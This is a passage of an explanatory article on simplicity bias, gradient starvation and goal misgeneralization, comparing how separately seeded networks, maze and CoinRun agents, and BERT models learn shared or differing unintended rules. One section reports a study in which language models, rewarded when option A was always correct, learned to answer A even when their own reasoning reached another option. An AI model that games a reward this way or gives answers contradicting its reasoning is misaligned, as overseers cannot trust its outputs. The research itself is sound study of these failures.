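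The researchers distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their main experiments, they combined two features in each input and controlled availability by scaling one up relative to the other. They averaged the results over ten runs. When both features predicted the label 90 per cent of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive.

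Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for very wide networks with two layers. Let a₁ and a₂ be the availabilities of the features, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be numbers that rise with their predictivity. If the network's units apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, the network is biased towards the more available feature whenever

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂) > 0.

When two features are equally predictive, μ₁ = μ₂ and both brackets have the same sign, so the network always favours the more available feature. If the second feature is twice as available as the first, the network favours it unless μ₁ is more than twice μ₂. Under the researchers' conversion between μ and predictivity, the network would favour a feature that is right 75 per cent of the time over one that is right 90 per cent of the time but half as available. The derivation relies on several approximations,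 so the exact threshold matters less than the pattern. Under the same analysis, a purely linear network has no such bias.

The preference also appears in photographs from the Waterbirds dataset, which places birds against land or water backgrounds. ResNet18 relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing patches or colour from it made the network better at identifying birds against mismatched backgrounds. Availability and predictivity are hard to separate completely in such data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label rose.

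Cases in which availability outweighs predictivity are especially difficult for developers. Separately trained networks can agree on the shortcut even though the feedback contains evidence against it, since the shortcut is wrong more often than the intended feature.

### Features learned early weaken the signal for others

The way networks learn can strengthen a small initial preference. Most classifiers train by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces a penalty called the loss. For a choice between two labels, the usual loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, the amount by which the network's score favours the correct label. The strength of the push towards a larger margin is

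1 / (1 + e^m).

This is 0.5 at a margin of 0, where the network is undecided, and about 0.007 at a margin of 5, which is roughly 75 times weaker.

Suppose the assistant that can learn "be brief" or "be correct" learns about length first. Once length alone gives it a margin of 5 on every training question, the reward examples create almost no pressure to learn about correctness. The 2018 paper *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* named this effect "gradient starvation", in a setting where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones.

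Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated this with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network relied on horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Its loss was close to zero, but the boundary ran very near the points. Training for longer, switching to a different optimiser, changing the architecture and adding several standard safeguards against overfitting all failed to restore the curved boundary. A penalty on large output scores restored it by keeping the stronger feature from growing so much that the weaker one had no signal left.

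They also proved a version of the effect for two features whose learning interacts, in a simplified model of a wide network. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0.

Making the strong feature stronger reduces what the network learns about the weak one. This effect depends on the features' relative strength in the data and the network, so it would tend to push different runs in the same direction.

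### The dispute over optimiser and architecture

Gradient starvation results from the training procedure, whereas the share of weight space that a function occupies depends on the architecture. Researchers disagree about which matters more for how networks generalise. One way to find out is to remove gradient descent.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with a method they call guess and check. Like the crude form of training in the previous section, it draws complete sets of weights at random until one labels every training example correctly. Guessing is practical only with very small training sets. With these, the resulting networks were about as accurate on test examples as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of training, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Chiang and colleagues concluded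 that the tendency to generalise does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

In a small demonstration, Chiang and colleagues also showed that bad solutions exist. They deliberately trained networks to fit eleven examples while getting five test examples wrong, and the networks could do both. Nobody would have discovered this by looking only at normally trained networks.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and attributed the match to a poor choice of starting weights. They produced 2,000 small image networks with each method. All of the networks correctly labelled the same 16 handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, SGD reached 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guess and check reached 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent,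 while guess and check's accuracy barely changed.

The larger starting weights had produced large output scores, so as soon as a network labelled all the training digits correctly, its loss was low and its gradients were tiny. SGD therefore nearly stopped before it could improve the solution. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks found by guess and check. Almost all of these networks became more accurate, even though they already fitted every training example.

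Peleg and Hein also compared networks of different widths and depths. Making networks wider improved the results of SGD but hardly affected guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Making networks deeper lowered the accuracy of random networks and either lowered that of SGD or left it unchanged, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. They limit this finding about depth to small training sets, and note that deeper networks often do well with plenty of data.

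Mingard and colleagues favour the architecture as the explanation. In their experiments, SGD found functions of a given complexity with roughly the probability predicted from random weights, although they accept that SGD can add useful biases. The two positions are partly compatible. Random networks that fit 16 digits score well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the architecture contributes, and SGD accounts for the further rise to 96.3 per cent.

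These comparisons measure accuracy on familiar kinds of images, and do not directly test which of two compatible rules a network will follow on a probe. But the dispute affects how a developer should test agreement. If a shared preference comes mostly from the architecture, runs with different optimisers will still agree because of it. If it comes mostly from gradient descent, networks with different architectures will still share it as long as they are all trained by gradient descent.

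### Transformers and language models

Large language models are transformers, and recent experiments suggest that this architecture has a particularly strong simplicity bias. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared a small GPT-style transformer with a multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network. Each network had to decide whether a hidden half of the digits in a binary string contained an odd or an even number of ones, a rule that is harder to find in longer strings. The transformers handled wrong labels better than the perceptrons did. But they had difficulty learning complex rules even with large amounts of data, whereas the perceptrons improved steadily as they were given more.

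The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and was trained with different settings. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) draws a similar contrast, citing findings that transformers tend to learn simpler functions than LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, without any explicit pressure to do so.

In language modelling, several features can often predict the same text. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) lists memorised phrases, sentence templates, style and topic among them, and argues that a low loss indicates the model has learned the easiest one available. It proposes finding examples that a smaller model learns slowly and including them more often in training, which helps the larger model learn easy and difficult features at a more even pace.

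Making a model larger may not remove its simplicity bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that deep transformers typically learn interactions between a few inputs before those between many, and that larger models seem to add to the bias. A stronger bias can be useful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports experiments that varied the bias in CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text. After fine-tuning, models with a stronger bias did better on new kinds of images, while more complex models were better at resisting deliberately misleading changes to an image.

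### When more data changes the preference

A network biased towards simple rules will still learn a complex one if the complex rule fits the data sufficiently better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as sending the labels in the shortest possible message. The message first describes a rule and then corrects the rule's mistakes. A complex rule is therefore worth using only if it shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the description. In the paper's experiments, neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

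Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90 per cent of the time, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors adds about 0.47 bits per example, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description after about 1,900 examples. If the shortcut is right 99 per cent of the time, this takes about 11,000 examples. If the shortcut is always right on the training data, as colour was in the diagonal set, it needs no corrections and remains the shorter description however many such examples are added.

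Real networks may also fail to switch when they should, because training time is limited. Paren found that a transformer trained on 240,000 different examples could do worse than one trained on 8,000, even though the first was twice as wide and trained for twice as many steps. It learned more slowly with so many different examples, and its accuracy stayed low even on the training data.

### What counts as simple

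Shared preferences are harder to predict because researchers disagree on what "simple" means. Paren lists several definitions from earlier work. A feature might be simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes, if a network with few weights can learn it, if it varies slowly across the input, or if a linear function can read it from the network before training starts. Paren expects these measures to correlate in most practical cases, but they can diverge in specially constructed ones.

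All of these preferences depend on the format of the input. A network usually receives a colour image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. It can tell a red shape from a blue one by adding up the values in each grid, but to find the shape's orientation it has to compare values at many positions. If the researchers had instead supplied a list of four numbers, one for each cue, reading the orientation would have been no harder than reading the colour. In reinforcement learning, agents that have to reach an object in a maze can likewise learn to recognise it by a single colour channel. Kolmogorov complexity similarly depends on the programming language, because it measures the length of the shortest program. In a language with a built-in word for Goodman's "grue", the rule that all emeralds are grue is as short as the rule that they are green.

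Pretraining also changes which features are simple for a network to learn, because fine-tuning can easily use a feature the network already computes. On Waterbirds, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that a network without pretraining was less affected by the bird itself than a pretrained one. But pretraining does not reliably favour the intended feature. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were still sensitive to how available the background was.

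People usually classify solid objects by shape, whereas convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. Hermann and colleagues point out that such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. Language models usually receive text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so a spelling rule that looks obvious on the page may be hard to extract from the model's input. A developer who tries to guess which unintended rules the models might share, and considers only those that seem simple to a person, can therefore miss the one that every run has learned.

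## Do reinforcement learning agents learn the same unintended goal on every seed?

In reinforcement learning, the network is an agent that takes a series of actions in an environment, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. An agent that has learned an unintended rule may go to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game in which every level had a coin at its right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This behaviour was consistent across ten seeds.

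### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, an unintended goal that fitted the training reward. It differs from a mistake in the reward. If the designers had rewarded the agent for distance travelled to the right, an agent that ignored the coin would have earned full reward, and the reward would have been at fault. In the actual game, only the coin earned a reward, in both training and the test, so an agent that missed it earned nothing. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a faulty reward by the agent's poor score, in the new situation, on the reward that trained it.

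An agent can also score badly because it has lost its competence. In an unfamiliar level it might run into an enemy or get stuck against a crate. To tell this apart from pursuit of the wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first formula, p_agt, calculates how probable the path would be for something pursuing a goal R, averaged over every possible R using a prior η. The second does the same for "devices", which pursue no goal and only react in fixed ways to whatever the agent is facing. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt is on average larger than the second probability.

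The researchers checked the definition on paths they had constructed in a grid. The probability of goal-directed behaviour was 0.9999 for a path leading straight to the square where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for the video games they proposed a likely goal and checked whether the agents' behaviour fitted it.

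Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to learning of any kind and also require that the model still have the abilities it would need to pursue the intended goal in the new situation. A developer could confirm this by briefly tuning the model for that goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. A "goal" here is a description that fits what the model does, and more than one may fit.

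### The coin at the end of the level

The coin game, CoinRun, belongs to Procgen, a suite of games that generate new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left, and the coin is worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with different layouts, and the agents learned to handle obstacles they had never met. But the coin was beside the right-hand wall in every training level, so an agent could reach it by following either rule, "get the coin" or "go right".

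The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in between 0 and 20 per cent of the training levels. Placing it randomly in 2 per cent, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, made the agents far less likely to run past the coin, and larger shares helped further. The bias towards going right had produced the same behaviour on ten seeds, but a small share of levels in which going right and reaching the coin were different goals was enough to weaken it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that search for such levels automatically.

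Even the agents that had never seen a misplaced coin may not have ignored the coin entirely. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent running right would hit it by accident. The agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten seeds. Their agents also ran to the end of the level, and earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The main result therefore held for a different learner as well as for different seeds, although both learners were image networks trained by reinforcement learning.

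In a second game, the agent was a mouse in a maze and the reward was a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues then put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

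The CoinRun agents' behaviour fits "go to the wall" as well as it fits "go right", both in training and when the coin has moved. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the network's critic, a second output that estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses the moves, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts of the network had learned different rules from the same rewards, and moving the coin could not have revealed this on any number of seeds.

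### Shields without monsters

Shah and colleagues give an example in which the unintended goal is a means to the intended one. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys the monster that hits it, but picking one up earns nothing. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so an agent that always put shields before apples did well. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept choosing shields over apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had spent time without monsters during training, and did not make this mistake.

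The agents from the short episodes did not pursue shields exclusively. On average, their behaviour fell between the intended goal and the most extreme unintended one. Shah and colleagues trained ten seeds for each episode length, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight. This is a reasonable way to show typical behaviour, but it removes the runs most likely to differ from the rest. The average also does not show whether all eight agents moderately favoured shields or some favoured them strongly and others not at all.

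### A yellow gem or a red line

The most informative experiment on agreement between seeds began as another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a random place so that the agent could not rely on location. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. Choosing either was consistent with training, because the reward had not distinguished colour from shape. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the line blocked the way to the gem.

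Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, started from the same code and found that objects often disappear from the images the agent receives. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, which leaves an object in a large maze only a few pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Suppose these disappearances are independent, and an agent with no preference goes to the only object it can see, or chooses at random when it can see both or neither. It would then reach the gem first in about 65 per cent of levels. The observed 89 per cent is well above that, but comparing it with 50 per cent makes the preference for colour look stronger than it was.

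Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze that was always five squares by five and had no dead ends, so neither object could block the only route to the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. A training run now took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and observe them over more than 10 million episodes.

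Since goal misgeneralization requires the agent to stay competent, the researchers recorded two numbers for each agent over the same 1,000 unfamiliar levels. They measured competence by the average number of steps the agent took to reach either object. A trained agent needed about 4 steps, and one moving at random needed about 96. This average can mislead because an agent that gets stuck runs until the episode ends at 500 steps. An agent that solved 60 per cent of levels in 4 steps and got stuck in the rest would average about 202, worse than one moving at random. The researchers report that such cases were rare.

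The researchers measured preference as the share of levels in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent that sought only that object would still score below 100 per cent, because it would sometimes cross the other object on its way. To estimate the maximum score, they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, which it could not have been seeking. It stepped on the invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated 80 per cent as a full preference for the given object, 50 per cent as no preference, and 20 per cent as a full preference for the other object.

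### How the consensus came apart

The first experiment trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line against the game's usual textured backgrounds. The seed changed only the starting weights and the training levels. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem. Several were equally competent but showed no preference. Someone who saw only this result could reasonably have reported that most of the agents had learned to seek yellow things.

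Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line in the test with a green one, without training the agents further. Many agents now preferred the line to the yellow gem, although others still went to the gem, and nearly all remained competent. If the agents had learned "go to yellow", changing the line from one wrong colour to another should have made no difference. With a blue line, some agents lost competence. How far the agents agreed, and whether they seemed to follow colour or shape, depended on which line colour the researchers used in the test.

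This happens because the agent receives each image as three separate grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so a yellow line appears in both the red and the green channel. An agent can find the line using either channel alone, and the reward does not favour one over the other. The next table shows what each channel contains in the tests when the background is black.

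| Objects in the test | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see the red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. If the line is green instead, the same agent sees both objects, and the line looks exactly like the one it sought in training, so it may choose the line and appear to prefer shape. An agent that relies on the red channel does the reverse.

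This account predicts that the red-line and green-line tests will give similar results overall if agents trained from different seeds rely on the two channels about equally often. The results differed with textured backgrounds, which contain more of some colours than others and so make an object easier to see in one channel than in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, and the results of the two tests looked much more alike. When given a choice between a red line and a green one, these agents divided roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels.

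Ramanauskas and Şimşek also compared individual agents. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one should be those using the green channel, so they should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In a linear fit, differences in the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). This is good support for the explanation, but the researchers had expected a closer fit. One agent, called Agent-8894 after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

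The choice of channel probably accounts for much of the apparent conflict between colour and shape, but not all of it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a separate group of 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Red appears in only one channel, so these agents had no choice of channel, and the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. They then tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel, the yellow line looks exactly like the training object, yet only about half of the agents pursued it and the rest went to the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

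The near-consensus on the original red-line test was thus due in large part to the background textures and to the storage of yellow as red plus green. Both were accidental features of the game's images, unrelated to what the designers wanted. All of the first 100 runs shared them, so another thousand seeds would have given the same impression. The researchers discovered the cause by changing the line's colour in the test and then changing the backgrounds.

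### One agent in 512

In their largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. Because white appears in all three colour channels, the agents had more ways to learn the task. The researchers measured every agent's preference and competence in eleven tests with different pairs of objects. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Two others showed no preference between the white line they had trained on and a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines in the test were pure red, green or blue.

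Chance variation between levels cannot explain Agent-439's behaviour, because each test covered 1,000 levels and the preference was strong. The frequency of such agents is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. The researchers also found Agent-439 by searching the results for anything unusual, and with 22 measurements for each of 512 agents, some agent was likely to stand out in some way. The rate of this particular oddity is therefore weak evidence of how often a new agent would be odd in a way that mattered.

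If the true rate is 1 in 512, ten runs have only a 2 per cent chance of including such an agent, and a hundred runs have an 18 per cent chance. A developer would need about 1,500 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The ten seeds behind the CoinRun and maze results could easily have agreed even if training occasionally produces agents of this kind. Their agreement was evidence about what usually happens, but a company that releases one model needs to know what happened on the seed it used. Agent-439 would have passed a test of whether it could reach the white line, just as the others did.

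### Larger agents and language models

Few researchers have repeated this kind of experiment with many seeds on larger agents or language models, partly because of the computation required. At 40 hours a run, training 100 agents in the original maze would take about 4,000 hours on one processor, and that network was tiny by current standards. Ramanauskas and Şimşek considered such experiments infeasible for the most advanced models.

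Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents, but they varied the training history across agents and used only one seed for each. The agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and some then trained on a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally had more influence than colour on which new objects the agents pursued, whereas colour had more influence in Langosco and colleagues' maze and in the image classifiers that Scimeca and colleagues studied.

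Brown and Young attribute the influence of shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. But Langosco and colleagues used a convolutional network and the same training algorithm, so that bias alone cannot explain why the two studies disagree. The studies used different image sizes, objects and mazes, and no experiment has yet shown which difference was responsible, so any claim that maze agents prefer colour needs to specify the maze.

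The agents' preferences were also orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the method that ranks chess players, and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. This was right for about 90 per cent of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores. An agent can thus behave as though it has a stable set of values even when choosing between new objects, where its training reward did not require consistency. The agents' preferences also depended on their training history, since features of the first training object continued to attract them after they had trained on the second.

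In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close counterpart, for language models, to the coin at the end of the level. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A the correct answer. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the correct option, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. They trained ten models from three families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, with three seeds each. As a control, they trained the same models on the same questions with the correct answers in varying positions.

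On 135 new questions with the answers in random positions, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights chose A 99 per cent of the time and was right 26 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing. The control version was right about 67 per cent of the time. The Llama model with 8 billion weights chose A 94 per cent of the time. The larger Qwen models mostly continued to solve the problems, although they had received the same reward for the same questions. The Llama model was larger than one of these Qwen models, so size was not the only factor.

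Some of the models that chose A had clearly kept their mathematical ability. One model worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. Mishra and colleagues used a second language model to look for such cases, where the reasoning supports the right answer but the model selects a wrong one. These cases made up about 66 per cent of all answers from the Qwen model with 3 billion weights, against 6 per cent in the control version. This fits the definition of goal misgeneralization well. The evidence is weaker for the smallest models. Such cases were no more common in models trained with A always correct than in the controls, and the models may have reasoned badly.

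Seeds affected how quickly the models moved towards A and how strongly they preferred it in the end. In some models the preference also spread to questions on other subjects, such as biology and formal logic. All three seeds of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model chose A on between 72 and 80 per cent of these questions, compared with 24 to 32 per cent in the controls. But the three runs of each model started from the same pretrained weights, which may have limited how much they could differ. With only three runs, even if all of them agree, the upper 95 per cent limit on the chance that a fourth would behave differently is 0.63.

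## What do disagreeing seeds prove that agreeing seeds do not?

Suppose ten assistants all earned full reward in training, but when asked for the number of days in February, eight choose "28" and two choose "28, or 29 in a leap year". The developer now has examples of two rules that fit the same reward, and so knows, without estimating the learner's bias, that the reward left the choice open. If all ten had chosen "28", the developer could not have known from their answers whether the reward left the choice open.

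Disagreeing seeds prove that neither the feedback nor the architecture, the optimiser and everything else the runs shared was enough to determine a single rule. Each seed's rule fits the feedback, so if two seeds learn different rules, at least two rules fit. When all the seeds learn the same rule, the number of rules that fit could still be one or thousands, because the learner may be able to reach only one of them.

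Disagreement between seeds proves that the feedback did not fix the behaviour only if the disagreeing run fits the feedback as well as the others do. A run that failed to train is not evidence about which rules are compatible with the feedback. The seeds should also disagree on many probes of the same kind, because models that follow nearly the same rule can differ on a borderline case. A very rare exception, like the one maze agent in 512 that preferred a white gem to a yellow line, proves only that another compatible rule exists. The feedback may still fix the behaviour in all but a small share of runs.

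### Variation as a sign of underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues used variation between seeds to diagnose why models fail after deployment. They distinguish two causes. One is underspecification, where the same pipeline could return many equally accurate predictors. The other is a conflict built into the data, where the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to rely on a misleading cue, so every well-trained model should fail in a similar way. If some models fail much worse than others that are equally accurate on the training distribution, the worst failures cannot have been necessary for that accuracy.

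In one case study, researchers trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The training labels were compatible with networks that handled pixelation better or worse, and the ordinary test did not reveal this difference. When the researchers changed the brightness of the photographs instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so how much the 50 networks appeared to differ depended on the test.

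D'Amour and colleagues warn that varying only the seed underestimates the effect of underspecification. New seeds sample the predictors that one learner tends to reach, and a different architecture or optimiser might reach others.

### Uniform failure without a conflict

A shared bias can make every run fail in the same way, so uniform failure does not show that the data contain a conflict. For example, thirty networks of three architectures all relied on colour, although shape, scale and orientation predicted the labels equally well.

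Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tested many more seeds. They made images from four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph of an object. Each block predicted the label in the training images. They trained 32 networks with different seeds and repeated this five times. Every network relied on the digit alone. When only one of the other blocks predicted the label, the networks did no better than chance.

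When 160 runs all agree, the rule of three puts the rate of disagreement below about 2 per cent. But the labels also fitted other rules. Teney and colleagues showed this by training 32 networks together on the same images, with a penalty for relying on the same features. In all five repetitions, some of the networks used each of the other blocks. The best reached about 82 per cent accuracy from the house number, 69 per cent from the clothing and 61 per cent from the photograph. Each score is below what networks achieve when only that block predicts the label, but well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

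*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar result on synthetic data with several features that each predicted the label perfectly. Networks relied on the simplest feature and ignored the rest, but they reached 100 per cent accuracy with the complex features once the researchers removed the simplest one.

Networks can fail together even when the intended feature predicts the label better than the shortcut does. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with 300 inputs. The first always matched the label. The second, the shortcut, had values ten times as large and matched the label in 90 per cent of training examples but only 10 per cent of test examples. The other 298 were random noise. A model that used only the first input would have made no mistakes in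 either set. The trained model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but fewer than 40 per cent of the test examples.

The training procedure causes this failure. On data that a linear model can separate perfectly, gradient descent with the usual loss approaches the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut's values were so large, a small weight on it produced a large margin in most examples. The model fitted the exceptions by memorising their noise. This end point does not depend on the starting weights, so new seeds trained on the same examples would fail in the same way. Someone who took uniform failure as proof of a conflict would wrongly blame the data, since the best predictor on the training distribution ignores the shortcut. Puli and colleagues reduced the problem on several image and language tasks by changing the loss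 to favour similar margins on all examples.

A developer could deliberately search for other compatible rules, but finding none would be weak evidence that none exist. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that overcame the simplicity bias on images combining a digit with a photograph, but became ineffective on more complex networks and tasks.

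### One hundred copies of BERT

Language models trained on ordinary text can disagree on one kind of test and agree on another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to predict whether one sentence implies another. The runs used the same pretrained weights and training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

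All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out examples from the same collection. On average, pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 models labelled 6,526 correctly and 526 incorrectly. Some of the 526 are probably mislabelled, and others require counting or knowledge of the world.

The researchers then tested for a shortcut, the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model following this rule would wrongly say that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps of subject and object ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, so the training labels did not determine how far a model would rely on the shortcut. This range does not show that any model had learned the intended rule, since chance is 50 per cent and even the best model was only modestly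 above it.

The same models agreed on passive sentences. They had to decide, for example, whether "The student was stopped by the doctor" implies "The student stopped the doctor". It does not, but all 100 models scored between 0 and 4 per cent on such examples. When the second sentence did follow from a passive one, the models scored between 99 and 100 per cent. A developer who had tested only those examples would have seen 100 runs agree on the right answer, even though the same runs almost always said yes when the right answer was no. Agreement on the passives does not show whether the training labels favoured this error or BERT's pretraining led every run to it.

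The variation on swapped sentences reflected two kinds of model, not just noise around one typical model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work that grouped the same 100 models by whether a path of low training loss connects their weights. The resulting two groups almost matched those based on performance on the probes. Models in one group made some use of grammar, while those in the other treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words.

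### How the data mixture settles a grammatical rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, produced both consensus and disagreement among models by controlling the training data. Their small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "Does", because "does" belongs to the main clause. A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb will begin with "Doesn't" instead. Qin and colleagues call the correct rule hierarchical and the other linear. The training questions came only from statements on which the two rules give the same result, so the remaining statements could be used to test which rule a model had learned.

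The models' second task was to copy statements unchanged. Copying doesn't teach a model how to form a question, but the researchers varied which sentences the models copied. Some had a clause between the subject and its verb, like the unicorn sentence, which linguists call centre embedding. In others, any extra clause came at the end. When no copied sentence had centre embedding, all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When every copied sentence had it, the seeds strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. In both cases, all the models scored 100 per cent on questions of the familiar kind.

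Both conditions used the same question examples, so a researcher who counted only those examples as feedback could have found strong agreement in either condition. To conclude that a change in the feedback had changed the rule, the researcher would also have to count the copied sentences as feedback.

Mixtures of the two kinds of sentence produced splits. With 10 per cent of the copied sentences lacking centre embedding, for instance, some seeds settled on the hierarchical rule and others on the linear one. Still others never settled, and their accuracy on the probes rose and fell throughout training while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed high. To measure this, Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and averaged the absolute change in its accuracy on the probes:

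TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|,

where T is the set of tests and Acc_t is the accuracy at test t. Runs with low values ended near either 0 or 100 per cent. An average over all 50 seeds would have hidden this, since a group split evenly between the two rules has the same average as a group of models that each guess.

The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than five structures among centre-embedded sentences, the models handled structures they had seen but did not extend the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the seeds reliably learned the hierarchical rule. But when 99 per cent of the copied sentences lacked centre embedding, greater variety in the rest led the seeds to settle on the incorrect, linear rule. Qin and colleagues caution that these results come from an artificial language and may not carry over to larger models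 trained on many tasks.

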